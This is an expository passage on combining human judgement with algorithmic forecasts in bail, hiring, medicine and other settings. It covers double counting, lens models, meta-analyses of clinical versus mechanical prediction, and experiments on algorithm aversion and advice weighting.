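Suppose that, among defendants with the same score, 30% of those who would miss court have just lost their housing, compared with 10% of those who would appear. The judge should then multiply the odds of a missed court date by 3, the ratio of the two shares. A score of 20% means odds of 0.25, so the new odds are 0.75, or a 43% chance, which is above the threshold and justifies an override. If the shares were 15% and 10%, the factor would be 1.5, the odds 0.375 and the chance 27%, and the judge should still release the defendant.

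Counting people gives the same answers. Of 100 defendants with a score of 20%, 20 would miss court and 80 would appear. If the factor is 3, the defendants who have lost their lodgings include 6 of the 20 and 8 of the 80, so 43% of them (6 out of 14) would miss court. A threshold of 30% implies that detaining someone who would have missed court does 7 units of good, while detaining someone who would have appeared does 3 units of harm. Detaining all 14 does 42 units of good and 24 of harm. If the factor is 1.5, the group includes 3 of the 20 and 8 of the 80, and detaining all 11 does 21 units of good and 24 of harm.

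The further a score is from the threshold, the stronger the evidence needed to override it. At a score of 20%, a fact has to multiply the odds by more than 1.7 to justify detention. At 28%, a factor of 1.1 is almost enough, while at 5% the judge would need a factor of more than 8.

As with the defendants who came to their hearing without a relative, the forecast for everyone else has to change too. If the 14 who have lost their lodgings have three times the risk of the 86 who have kept theirs, the risk for the 86 is 16%. A judge who raises the forecast for the 14 but leaves the rest at 20% will therefore overestimate risk on average.

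### Facts that the score already reflects

The factor has to come from comparing people with the same score, and it is easy to get wrong. In the invented county formula from the previous section, two earlier failures to appear multiply the odds by about 2.7. A judge who sees a score of 20%, notices two earlier failures in the file and adjusts for them again will arrive at 40%. The score already reflects those failures, so the right factor is 1 and the estimate should stay at 20%.

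Lost lodgings are harder to judge because the score may already partly reflect them. Suppose that, across all defendants, losing one's lodgings triples the odds of missing court, but mainly because people with unstable housing have often missed court before. The score includes those earlier failures, so among defendants with the same score, losing one's lodgings might multiply the odds by only 1.5. A judge who has seen many such defendants could be right that their odds are three times as high, apply that factor to the score, and detain a man because his estimated risk is 43% when it is really 27%.

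This is double counting. It comes from treating one's own view and the algorithm's forecast as independent when they rest partly on the same facts, which economists call correlation neglect. The judge can avoid it only by knowing which facts the algorithm uses and how closely the facts outside its data are correlated with those inside. A list of the inputs is enough to avoid double counting the earlier failures to appear, but not the lodgings, because they are outside the data and the judge would also need to know how closely they are correlated with the facts in it.

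### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* began much of this research, gave the best-known argument for overrides. A formula may accurately forecast whether someone will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should disregard the forecast. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare in the data. Similarly, a defendant who will be in hospital on the day of his hearing will probably miss it, whatever his record.

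Meehl also warned that clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'" of the broken-leg kind, and would be more accurate overall if they relied on the formula alone. He wrote this in a 1989 article with Dawes and Faust, quoted by CogSci Summaries.

The more decisive the facts behind a judge's correct overrides, the more mistaken ones the judge can make before overriding does more harm than good. With the same threshold of 30%, detaining a defendant whose risk is really 90% does 6 units of good (0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 3). Detaining one whose risk is really 20%, because of a fact that only seemed important, does 1 unit of harm, so six such mistakes cancel out one true broken leg. If a fact raises the risk only to 43%, the gain is about 1.3 units, and two mistakes outweigh one correct override. Overrides based on moderately informative facts therefore have to be right nearly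 half the time, and most of what a judge learns at a hearing is probably of this sort.

*Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* includes Meehl's account of an early study by Melton. Fourteen counsellors forecast the first-year grades of 543 students, each after an interview of 45 minutes to an hour, while a formula used only an aptitude test and the student's rank at school. Eleven counsellors were less accurate than the formula, and the other three were not significantly more accurate. Counsellors who knew the formula's forecast still tended to do worse than the formula, although this result was of borderline significance. The counsellors were graduate students, and more experienced ones might have judged better when to depart from the formula. But the formula did help the weaker counsellors, who forecast as well as the good ones once they could use it.

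### What two probabilities leave open

A computer cannot correctly combine a judge's probability with an algorithm's from the two numbers alone, because the answer also depends on how much the facts behind them overlap. Suppose 5% of all defendants miss court, and a well-calibrated judge and a well-calibrated algorithm both put one man's chance at 20%. If both estimates are based on the same facts, his chance is 20%. If they are based on entirely separate facts, each set of facts multiplies the odds by 4.75, and together they raise his chance to 54%.

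In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Peng, Garg and Kleinberg prove a general result of this kind about fixed rules that turn two calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision. If such a rule is never to do worse than the less accurate forecaster, however the two forecasts are related, it must in effect always follow the same forecaster. The exception is that it can safely follow the other forecaster when that forecaster is certain. This covers a true broken-leg case, but not a judge who has moved from 20% to 43%. The theorem applies only when nothing is known about how the judge's forecasts and the algorithm's are related, so a court that has data on this can do better.

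The gains can be very large when the person and the algorithm have separate evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an algorithm each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who do not. Taken alone, a flag from either means a 6.5% chance of disease, but flags from both mean an 83.1% chance. A hospital that treats people whose chance of disease is above 50% would treat nobody based on one flag alone. If the doctor and the algorithm always flagged the same people, though, the second flag would add no information and the chance would still be 6.5%.

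A person and an algorithm can also do better together than either alone by dividing the cases between them rather than pooling evidence on each one. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) summarises a model, studied by Donahue and colleagues (2022), in which the combined error on each type of case lies between the person's and the algorithm's. This assumption rules out the cancelling of errors that makes averaging work, so the combination can have a lower error than both only across several types of case, not within one.

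For a person and an algorithm together to beat either alone, each must be better at some type of case, and someone has to recognise which cases are which. Suppose 90% of cases are ordinary and the rest are unusual. The algorithm is wrong in 10% of ordinary cases and 50% of unusual ones, while the person is wrong in 20% of both. Overall, the algorithm is wrong in 14% of cases and the person in 20%. A combination whose error rate always lies 70% of the way from the person's to the algorithm's is wrong in 15.8% of cases, and no other fixed proportion gets below 14%. If its error rate instead lies 80% of the way towards that of whichever is better at each type of case, it is wrong in 13.4%. The gain here is small because only a tenth of cases are unusual.

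### A model of correlation neglect

Amin and colleagues also work out how much double counting worsens forecasts as algorithms improve. In their model, a person and an algorithm forecast some quantity, such as a student's mark, from a common pool of small clues. All the clues are equally informative and their errors are independent. The person sees the average of his own clues and the average of the algorithm's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the algorithm's clues that the person also has.

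Let τH and τA measure how much information the person and the algorithm have, in proportion to their numbers of clues, and let τ0 measure what everyone knows beforehand. The expected squared error is 1/(τ0 + τH) for the person alone and 1/(τ0 + τA) for the algorithm alone. A person who neglects the correlation weights the two averages as if they had no clues in common. With T standing for τ0 + τH + τA, his expected squared error is

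1/T + 2λτA/T²

The first term is the error he would have if there really were no overlap, and the second is the penalty for overlap.

In the table's example, the person has 20 clues, which include half of the algorithm's clues. What everyone knows beforehand is worth another 20. Errors are scaled so that someone with no clues would have an error of 1. The person alone has an error of 0.500 in every row.

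| Algorithm's clues | Of which shared | Algorithm alone | Correct combination | Combination that ignores overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.667 | 0.467 | 0.480 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| 30 | 15 | 0.400 | 0.385 | 0.408 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.375 |

A person who correctly combines his own forecast with the algorithm's can never do worse than either alone, since he could always give one of them no weight. He does better than both as long as he has clues that the algorithm lacks. In the last row, the algorithm has all 20 of his clues, so he adds nothing. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, states this exception.

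The person who ignores the overlap does nearly as well at first, because counting five clues twice reduces his accuracy only slightly when the algorithm is weak. As the algorithm improves, the correct weight on his own view falls towards zero, but he reduces it too slowly. In the last row, he weights the algorithm's average and his own in the ratio 40 to 20, although the algorithm's 40 clues already include his 20. From about 28 clues onwards, the algorithm alone is more accurate than he is with its help. Amin and colleagues show that such a point exists for any overlap above zero, and conclude that automation is eventually unavoidable if algorithms keep improving and people do not learn to use them better.

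A weak algorithm can also make a person's forecasts worse if the person already has more than half of its clues. If it has 10 clues and he shares 8 of them, using it raises his error from 0.500 to 0.528, because he gains only two new clues and counts the other eight twice. In this example, when the overlap is above 75%, the two together cannot beat both the person alone and the algorithm alone at any level of accuracy.

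### Whether the assumptions hold

The prediction that the algorithm eventually wins assumes that it can keep gaining clues while the overlap stays the same, but an algorithm can only use what someone has recorded. Suppose only 5 of the person's 20 clues are recorded, and the records hold 25 clues in all. The overlap is then 20%, and the algorithm would need about 62 clues to outdo a person who uses it and double counts, but it can never have more than 25. With all 25, its error is 0.444, while the person's is 0.355 despite the double counting. The algorithm may therefore never win where much of the useful information goes unrecorded, unless new data sources widen what it can use, which Amin and colleagues acknowledge could happen.

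The model also assumes that people use their own clues perfectly, and this assumption matters in court. All nine facts in the Public Safety Assessment concern a defendant's age, charges and record, which a judge can read in the file. The overlap is close to 100%, so under the model the score should be useless to a judge. But real judges also respond to noise and may weight the facts badly, and a score can help with both even if it contains no new information. The averaging formula allows for this because it uses total errors, whatever their source. The model is more useful for explaining how a careful expert can misuse an algorithm than for deciding whether a particular court should have one.

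It also assumes that people trust the algorithm as much as its accuracy warrants. Kong and colleagues relax this assumption by letting a person give the algorithm's evidence more or less weight than a correct calculation would. When someone double counts, trusting the algorithm too little limits the harm from a weak algorithm that mostly repeats what he knows. But he also gains less from a strong one, so the algorithm alone overtakes the pair sooner.

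They tested this version on ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing a language model's response. The 315 workers in the analysis were right 61% of the time alone and 82% with help. Those who had help from GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, were right 85% of the time, but GPT-4o alone was right 88% of the time. With Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller model from Meta, the pair and the model alone were both right about 79% of the time.

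Double counting explains little of the shortfall with GPT-4o. Kong and colleagues estimate that only 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's overlapped with what the workers knew, and their data ruled out workers ignoring the overlap completely. The workers trusted the models too little, giving the models' answers about a quarter of the weight that a correct calculation would. So the algorithm can outdo the pair, as the earlier model predicts, but here the main reason is too little trust rather than double counting. These results come from quiz questions and may not apply to bail hearings, where the overlap is much higher. There is also evidence of correlation neglect among radiologists, who read the same images as the algorithm.

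Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the model's whenever they differed, using the worker's stated confidence and the model's usual accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the model's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. With Llama, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues attribute the drop to workers' ability to read the model's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule lacked.

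## Comparisons of experts and algorithms on the same cases

The examples in the previous section mostly used assumed accuracies for the person and the algorithm. Researchers can measure accuracy by having experts and an algorithm forecast the same cases and comparing their forecasts with the outcomes. For example, they might take the files of 100 students who enrolled some years ago, ask counsellors to forecast each student's grades, apply a formula to the same files, and calculate how closely each set of forecasts correlates with the real grades. In most such studies, the experts never see the algorithm's forecasts.

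### Meehl's comparison

Meehl's 1954 book distinguishes how someone gathers facts about a person from how they combine them. An expert who combines facts holistically forms an overall impression of the person and bases a forecast on it. Mechanical combination applies a fixed rule. For example, the Apgar score for newborn babies adds up ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for each of heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour.

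In *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) stress that holistic and mechanical methods can use the same facts. An interviewer can enter her impression of a candidate into a formula if she first scores it as a number. A forecast is still holistic if the expert followed no rule in making it, even if she can justify it in detail.

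Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with mechanical ones. In all but one, the mechanical forecasts were about as good as the clinicians' or better, according to Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*. When the two are equally accurate, the formula may still be cheaper because it can be used without long interviews like those in Melton's study.

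### Three meta-analyses

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) later pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. The rule was clearly more accurate in 63 studies and the expert in 8, while the two were similarly accurate in the other 65. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate.

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered only mental health practitioners, with 92 comparisons from 67 studies over 56 years of research. Statistical methods were somewhat more accurate than the practitioners overall, and 13% more accurate in the 48 comparisons that met the strictest standards, so poorly designed studies do not explain the advantage. The size of the advantage depended on what was being predicted, where the data came from, the kind of formula used and how much information was available.

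The most detailed figures concern hiring and university admissions. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies, excluding comparisons in which the formula used information the experts lacked. The table gives the average correlation between forecast and outcome.

| Outcome | Samples | Experts | Rule, ideal weights | Rule, weights from one sample |
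|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Average grade | 6 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The rule has two columns because many of the original studies tested it on the same people they had used to fit it, which exaggerates its accuracy. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. The first estimates how well the rule would do with the best weights for the whole population, and the second how well it would do on new people with the weights from the original sample. An employer who keeps updating the weights would get accuracy somewhere between the two. On the second, stricter estimate, the rule loses its advantage for advancement and for the other academic outcomes, but the experts are not more accurate than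 the rule on any outcome.

Neither the ideal rule nor the experts forecast job performance well, although the rule's correlation with performance is more than 50% higher. If forecasts and performance both follow bell curves, the rule would correctly pick the better of two random applicants about 64% of the time and the experts 59%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The difference still matters to an employer who hires many people. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer who hires 30% of applicants loses about a quarter of the benefit of its selection process by combining the information holistically.

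All these correlations are probably too low, because supervisors rate only the people who were hired and their ratings are noisy. Kuncel and colleagues did not have the data to correct for either problem, but they think a correction would widen the gap between formulas and experts. Before any corrections, the experts did better in only one of the 25 samples, a group of 38 graduate students. Faculty ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with the students' later achievement, compared with 0.54 for the formula.

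### Violence and diagnosis

The early evidence against experts' forecasts of violence was weaker than it looked. In 1981 the psychologist John Monahan reviewed the five studies then available and estimated that clinicians were right in no more than one in three predictions of violence. That rate is consistent with some skill, because if 10% of patients go on to be violent, a clinician who is right about a third of the patients she flags is doing more than three times as well as chance. A 1994 reanalysis by Mossman, described in Viljoen and colleagues' 2021 review, used a method that does not depend on a threshold and found that clinicians could distinguish violent from non-violent patients modestly better than chance.

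The same review found nine systematic reviews that compared structured and unstructured forecasts of offending. All favoured structured methods, but none had directly compared risk tools with unaided judgement. Viljoen and several of the same colleagues then carried out a meta-analysis of only direct comparisons, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), which covered 31 studies and 45,673 judgements of risk. The tools were significantly more accurate for violent, sexual and general offending, even after the researchers accounted for the studies' risk of bias. With so many judgements, however, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

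Doctors do better against rules when they diagnose. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 31 studies of 13 medical conditions, with 46 comparisons between a rule and a doctor's judgement. The rule and the doctor missed a similar share of diagnoses in 36 comparisons, while the rule missed more in eight and fewer in only two. In those two, the rule also wrongly classified more healthy people as ill, a trade-off a doctor could also have made by lowering her threshold for diagnosis.

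One likely reason is that doctors have better opportunities to learn. Meijer and colleagues cite the view that people develop skilled intuition only if what they judge is reasonably predictable and they find out whether they were right. A doctor who suspects a fracture can see the X-ray the same day. A recruiter may wait years to find out how a new employee turned out, and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Similarly, a bail judge never learns what the defendants she detains would have done if released.

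### Why rules do better

A rule's simplest advantage is that it uses the same weights for everyone. Meijer and colleagues illustrate mechanical scoring with invented candidates for a management job, including these two, whose scores are out of 5:

| | Ability test | Conscientiousness | Work and life history | Interview | Equal weights | Test and interview doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 13.5 | 19.5 |
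| Second candidate | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 13 | 20.5 |

Either set of weights is defensible, although they rank the candidates differently. But a manager who doubles the interview's weight for one candidate because it went well, but not for the next, judges them by different standards. Her ranking depends partly on which facts happened to catch her attention. Kuncel and colleagues consider this kind of inconsistency the most likely reason the experts did worse.

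Experts may also give facts the wrong weights, or leave some out. Judges say they consider many factors when they set bail. But in an experiment by Dhami and Ayton, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a rule that used only two factors best accounted for the decisions of 75.5% of participants.

Vivid but weak information is a particular problem because people can give it too much weight. Suppose an ability test has a correlation of 0.5 with job performance, an impression from an unstructured interview has a correlation of 0.1, and the two are unrelated to each other. If a manager gives the impression a fifth of the weight of the test, the combined score has a correlation of 0.51 with performance, slightly better than the test alone. If she weights them equally, the correlation falls to 0.42, worse than the test alone. Meijer and colleagues argue that people easily build coherent stories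 around such impressions. They also warn that a formula can become less accurate when it adds weaker facts to one strong predictor and weights them all equally.

Experts remain useful for choosing and recording the facts, even when they can't combine them into an accurate forecast. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* lists a study by Einhorn in which three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from 193 biopsy slides. Their overall judgements had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived. According to Dawes, however, a formula that combined the features the same pathologists had recorded from the slides did predict survival.

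### A model of the judge

If inconsistency is the main problem, an expert's own weights should predict better when a computer applies them. Researchers can test this by fitting a regression that uses the facts the expert saw to predict her forecasts instead of the outcomes. Suppose a judge adds an average of 10 percentage points to her forecast for an earlier failure to appear, but adds 5 in some cases and 15 in others for no good reason. The regression estimates the average and adds 10 every time. This model of the judge needs no data on outcomes, so an institution that has never recorded them could still build one.

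Psychologists analyse such models with a formula from what they call the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik in the 1950s. It breaks down the correlation between an expert's forecasts and the outcome, r, as follows:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- Re is the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the facts.
- Rs measures how consistently the expert follows her own average weights.
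- G is the correlation between forecasts made with the best weights and forecasts made with the expert's average weights.
- C measures whether the expert's departures from her own average weights are informative about the part of the outcome that the best weighted sum misses.

The model of the expert applies her average weights to every case, so its correlation with the outcome is G × Re. Suppose Re is 0.6, G is 0.8, Rs is 0.7 and C is zero. The expert's correlation with the outcome is then 0.34, compared with 0.48 for her model and 0.60 for the best rule. C would have to exceed 0.25 for the expert to beat her own model, and 0.46 for her to beat the best rule. Kuncel and colleagues report that C is typically zero or very small, citing a review of lens model studies by Karelaia and Hogarth.

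This finding doesn't settle how much a judge's private information is worth. In many lens model studies, the expert sees only a written profile with the same few facts that the formula uses, so departing from her weights can help only if those facts interact in ways that a weighted sum leaves out. C might be higher for a judge who can see who came to court with the defendant.

Models of the judges predicted better than the judges themselves in the three problems that Dawes used to test equal weights. The judges' forecasts had average correlations with the outcome of 0.28 for the psychiatric patients, 0.33 for the Illinois students and 0.19 for the Oregon students. The models' correlations were 0.31, 0.50 and 0.25. But the random weights mentioned earlier did about as well as the models for the patients and the Illinois students, and better for the Oregon students. The models may therefore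 have succeeded mainly because they were consistent and weighted each fact in the right direction, with little help from the experts' sense of how much each fact matters.

The method does not always work either. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, a meta-analysis of such models, lists medical results ranging from a gain of 0.12 in the correlation to a loss of 0.17. The largest gain was in a study of four clinical psychologists who judged patients from test results. The largest loss was among ten clinicians who estimated IQ from Rorschach inkblot tests, and whose departures from a fixed formula apparently helped. For Einhorn's pathologists the model made almost no difference, because consistency cannot improve a judgement unrelated to the outcome. Outside medicine, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a model fitted to bail judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the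 judges did.

### Lay forecasters of reoffending

More recent experiments have compared members of the public with risk tools. In 2018, Dressel and Farid gave online participants descriptions of real defendants and asked them to judge the risk of reoffending. According to Viljoen and colleagues' 2021 review, participants without special training were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in US courts. Matching COMPAS is not a very demanding test, since it is one of the six pretrial instruments with modest AUCs discussed earlier.

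The participants also had an advantage over judges, because they learned immediately after each of their 50 forecasts whether it was right. In a 2020 study, Lin and colleagues found that risk tools were significantly more accurate than people who received no feedback. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants in Biswas and colleagues' study, which also gave no feedback, did considerably worse than Dressel and Farid's.

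Feedback can make participants more accurate by teaching them the base rate, even if they get no better at ranking defendants by risk. Suppose 20 of 100 defendants reoffend. A participant who expects half of them to do so flags 50 people, including 15 of the 20, and is right about 60 defendants in all. Once she learns that reoffending is less common, she flags only the 20 she thinks most likely to reoffend. If 9 of those do, she is right about 78 defendants, although she ranks them as before. A risk tool fitted to past outcomes already reflects the base rate, so a comparison without feedback partly tests whether people know how common reoffending is.

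The tidy descriptions probably also helped the participants, who saw the same few relevant facts about every defendant, such as age and criminal history. Goel and colleagues, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, object that judges in real courts have to work through police reports, victim impact statements and unstructured clinical assessments. But a short description also removes any private information that a judge might have used well. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how people combine a few recorded facts than of how a judge would compare with the tool in court.

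### Objections to the evidence

Experiments that give experts only short written profiles can fairly be criticised for withholding information the experts normally use. This criticism applies less to the hiring studies. Kuncel and colleagues report that the experts in those studies knew the jobs and organisations, had extensive information about the applicants, and in many cases had more of it than the formula used. The extra information did not give them an advantage, but it could in cases where it is more decisive, as in Meehl's example of the broken leg.

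Experts can also adapt when circumstances change, while a formula keeps its old weights. Kuncel and colleagues reply that the main components of jobs have been stable for decades, and that a formula loses little accuracy unless a fact that used to count in someone's favour starts to count against them. They argue that even then, an employer would do better to put an expert's new weights into the formula than to let the expert judge each applicant. Their reply is more convincing for jobs than for courts, where a new reminder system or a change in policing can quickly alter the outcomes a tool forecasts.

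The age and quality of the studies are a bigger problem. In Kuncel and colleagues' meta-analysis, 19 of the 25 samples date from before 1990, and the oldest are from 1943. Of the 46 studies of unstructured forecasts of offending in Viljoen and colleagues' 2021 review, two-thirds were from the 1980s or earlier and 89% had a high risk of bias. Researchers may also have left some results unpublished, and Kuncel and colleagues suspect this would tend to favour rules. The 2025 meta-analysis partly answers these concerns for offending, since the tools kept their advantage after the adjustment for bias. For hiring and admissions, the finding that rules predict better is well supported, but the size of their advantage is much less certain.

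Many older studies of offending also treated decisions as forecasts, counting a parole board's refusal to release someone as a prediction that he would reoffend. But a board may keep a man in prison because his crime was grave, even if it thinks he is unlikely to commit another. If he is eventually released and stays out of trouble, a researcher will count the refusal as a failed prediction, although the board never made one. This is the problem of omitted payoffs, and it makes experts look like worse forecasters than they are. Studies that ask experts for an explicit forecast avoid it, but comparisons with real judges' decisions have to deal with it in other ways.

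### When the weaker forecaster can still help

An expert who forecasts less accurately than a rule may still have something to add, as with the admissions officer in the previous section. In Kuncel and colleagues' table, the average correlations with job performance are 0.44 for the rule's forecasts and 0.28 for the experts'. If the experts' forecasts correlate at 0.64 with the rule's, the best weighted combination of the two is no more accurate than the rule alone, but if they correlate at only 0.3, the best combination reaches a correlation of 0.47 with job performance. The averages are consistent with either case, so an employer would need to know how closely the experts' forecasts resemble the rule's before deciding whether to ignore the experts.

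A computer could make that small improvement by giving each forecast a fixed weight, but an expert considering an override must decide whether what she knows about the applicant justifies departing from the score. A study that compares her unaided forecasts with the rule's can show which are better, but it gives no direct evidence on whether she should override the rule once she has seen its forecast.

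## Experiments in which people are shown an algorithm's forecast

Researchers can study overrides directly by randomly choosing which people see an algorithm's forecast. Any systematic difference in accuracy between those who see it and those who don't is then due to the forecast. Most participants are volunteers with a few dollars at stake, but some experiments have used practising professionals.

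### How far people move towards advice

Many of these experiments use what psychologists call a judge-advisor design. A participant makes her own forecast, sees the algorithm's, and then gives a final forecast. Researchers calculate the weight she put on the advice as

(final forecast − own forecast) / (algorithm's forecast − own forecast)

Suppose a participant first estimates a defendant's chance of missing court at 40%, sees an algorithm's score of 20%, and revises her estimate to 34%. She has moved 6 points across a 20-point gap, so her weight on advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the score, 0.5 means she moved halfway to it, and 1 means she adopted it.

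The measure is unreliable when the two forecasts are close. If her first forecast had been 21%, moving one percentage point would have counted as a weight of 1. The measure also doesn't show whether she used the advice well, because the best weight depends on how accurate the algorithm is. For the admissions officer whose errors were slightly larger than the algorithm's, the best weight on the algorithm was about 0.6 or more, so 0.3 would have been too low, but it could be too high if the algorithm were much less accurate.

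### Aversion and appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had 2,367 participants across five studies choose whether to tie a bonus to a human's forecasts, usually their own, or to an algorithm's. In three studies, participants used eight facts, such as test scores and interview quality, to forecast how real business students had performed, as a percentile among their classmates. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Before choosing, some participants saw how the algorithm had performed on 10 or 15 cases, while others saw the human's performance, both or neither.

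The algorithm was better in every study. Its forecasts for the students correlated 0.53 with the outcomes, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. In the airline task, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.69. Yet people who had seen the algorithm's results were less likely to bet on it. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the algorithm do better, but as a group they were still among the least likely to choose it. Dietvorst and his colleagues call this algorithm aversion.

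Participants' confidence ratings help explain this result. In the first study, those who had not seen the algorithm perform rated their confidence in it at 3.0 to 3.2 out of 5, compared with 2.5 to 2.6 among those who had. Seeing their own results made no significant difference to participants' confidence in themselves.

It was reasonable for participants to lose some confidence in the algorithm. Its forecasts for the students were off by about 23 percentiles on average, compared with about 25 for someone who put every student at the 50th percentile. But the participants' own forecasts were off by about 27, so they had even less reason to trust themselves. The airline task is a clearer test of aversion because the algorithm's errors were only half as large as the participants'. Aversion appeared there too, although in the smaller of the two airline studies it was not statistically significant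 among people who had seen the algorithm perform better.

Participants in these studies had to accept all of the algorithm's forecasts or none of them, whereas a judge can follow a score in most cases and depart from it in others. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same three researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

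Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported the opposite tendency from six experiments, in which people generally relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In one experiment, participants estimated a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their estimate. Everyone got the same advice, but those told it came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for those told it came from other people. The pattern was similar for forecasts of songs' popularity and of how attractive one person would find another. It weakened when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people who made forecasts professionally. The professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

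The two sets of findings are compatible. Participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and they mostly compared it with other people. In the aversion studies, participants who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes also had more confidence in it than in the human. Participants who give the algorithm a weight of 0.45 still give more than half the weight to their own guess. A judge or doctor considering an override compares the algorithm with herself, often after seeing it fail, and people are most reluctant to follow an algorithm under those conditions.

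*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred the algorithm or robot by an average of 0.27 standard deviations where they saw it as more capable than a person and saw no need to treat each case individually. In all other settings, they preferred the human by an average of 0.50 standard deviations.

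Results vary widely around these averages. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* splits the settings at the median ratings of capability and need for individual treatment. In the group most favourable to algorithms, 80% of new studies would be expected to find a preference between 0.26 standard deviations for the human and 0.66 for the algorithm. Many of the pooled studies also asked about topics that have little to do with forecasting, such as restaurant robots and computer-written news. Still, most people probably think that bail and child protection call for individual treatment, so on this evidence some aversion is likely in those settings.

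Several experimenters have tried to reduce people's aversion to algorithms. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) pooled 32 such experiments and found that the interventions reduced aversion, with an average effect of 0.23. Changes to the setting, such as describing the task in more objective terms, had the largest effect, at 0.55. But someone who follows an algorithm more often will also follow more of its mistakes. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) argues that people should rely on an algorithm as much as its quality warrants, and that some resistance may be a matter of principle rather than a mistake.

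### The same weight in every case

A person can give an algorithm a sensible weight on average and still use it badly. Suppose an algorithm gives each of two defendants a 20% chance of missing his hearing. The judge puts the first at 40% because she has misread the importance of an old charge, and the second at 90% because she knows he will be in hospital that day. She should accept the algorithm's estimate for the first and disregard it for the second. If she averages her estimate with the algorithm's both times, she gets 30% and 55%, moving too far from the algorithm's estimate for the first defendant and not far enough for the second.

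In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) found that people tend to give an algorithm roughly the same weight whether or not they have valuable information that it lacks. The researchers call this habit naive advice weighting. Participants in their online experiment forecast demand for 20 products while they could see the algorithm's forecasts. The researchers estimate that naive advice weighting raised forecast errors by 20% to 61%.

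Two remedies helped in later experiments. Telling participants which facts the algorithm used, without explaining how it used them, reduced errors by 25%. Steering participants away from averaging, so that they started from the algorithm's forecast and adjusted it only for their private information, reduced errors by 34%. The judge who adjusted a score because a defendant had lost their lodgings followed this second procedure, although it may be harder to know how much a fact adds to the score in court than when forecasting product demand.

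In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited laypeople online to read short descriptions of real defendants and estimate the chance that each would miss court or be rearrested before trial. Some participants also saw a risk score from an algorithm that Green and Chen had fitted to past court records. The score improved participants' forecasts, but these were still less accurate than the score alone. Participants were also poor judges of how accurate their own forecasts and the algorithm's were.

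The descriptions came from the same kind of records as the score, so participants had little or no information that the algorithm lacked, and almost any departure from the score was likely to be noise. However, the departures differed by race, and using the scores led participants to forecast higher risks for Black defendants and lower risks for white defendants. A court could therefore adopt an algorithm with equal error rates for two groups and still treat the groups unequally, if judges more readily raise their risk estimates in response to the score for one group than for the other.

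### Radiologists with and without an algorithm

Lay participants reading summaries have little to add to an algorithm's score, so an experiment with professionals who have information the algorithm lacks is a better test of overrides. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, revised August 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists read the chest X-rays of past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with an algorithm's forecasts, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and all three together.

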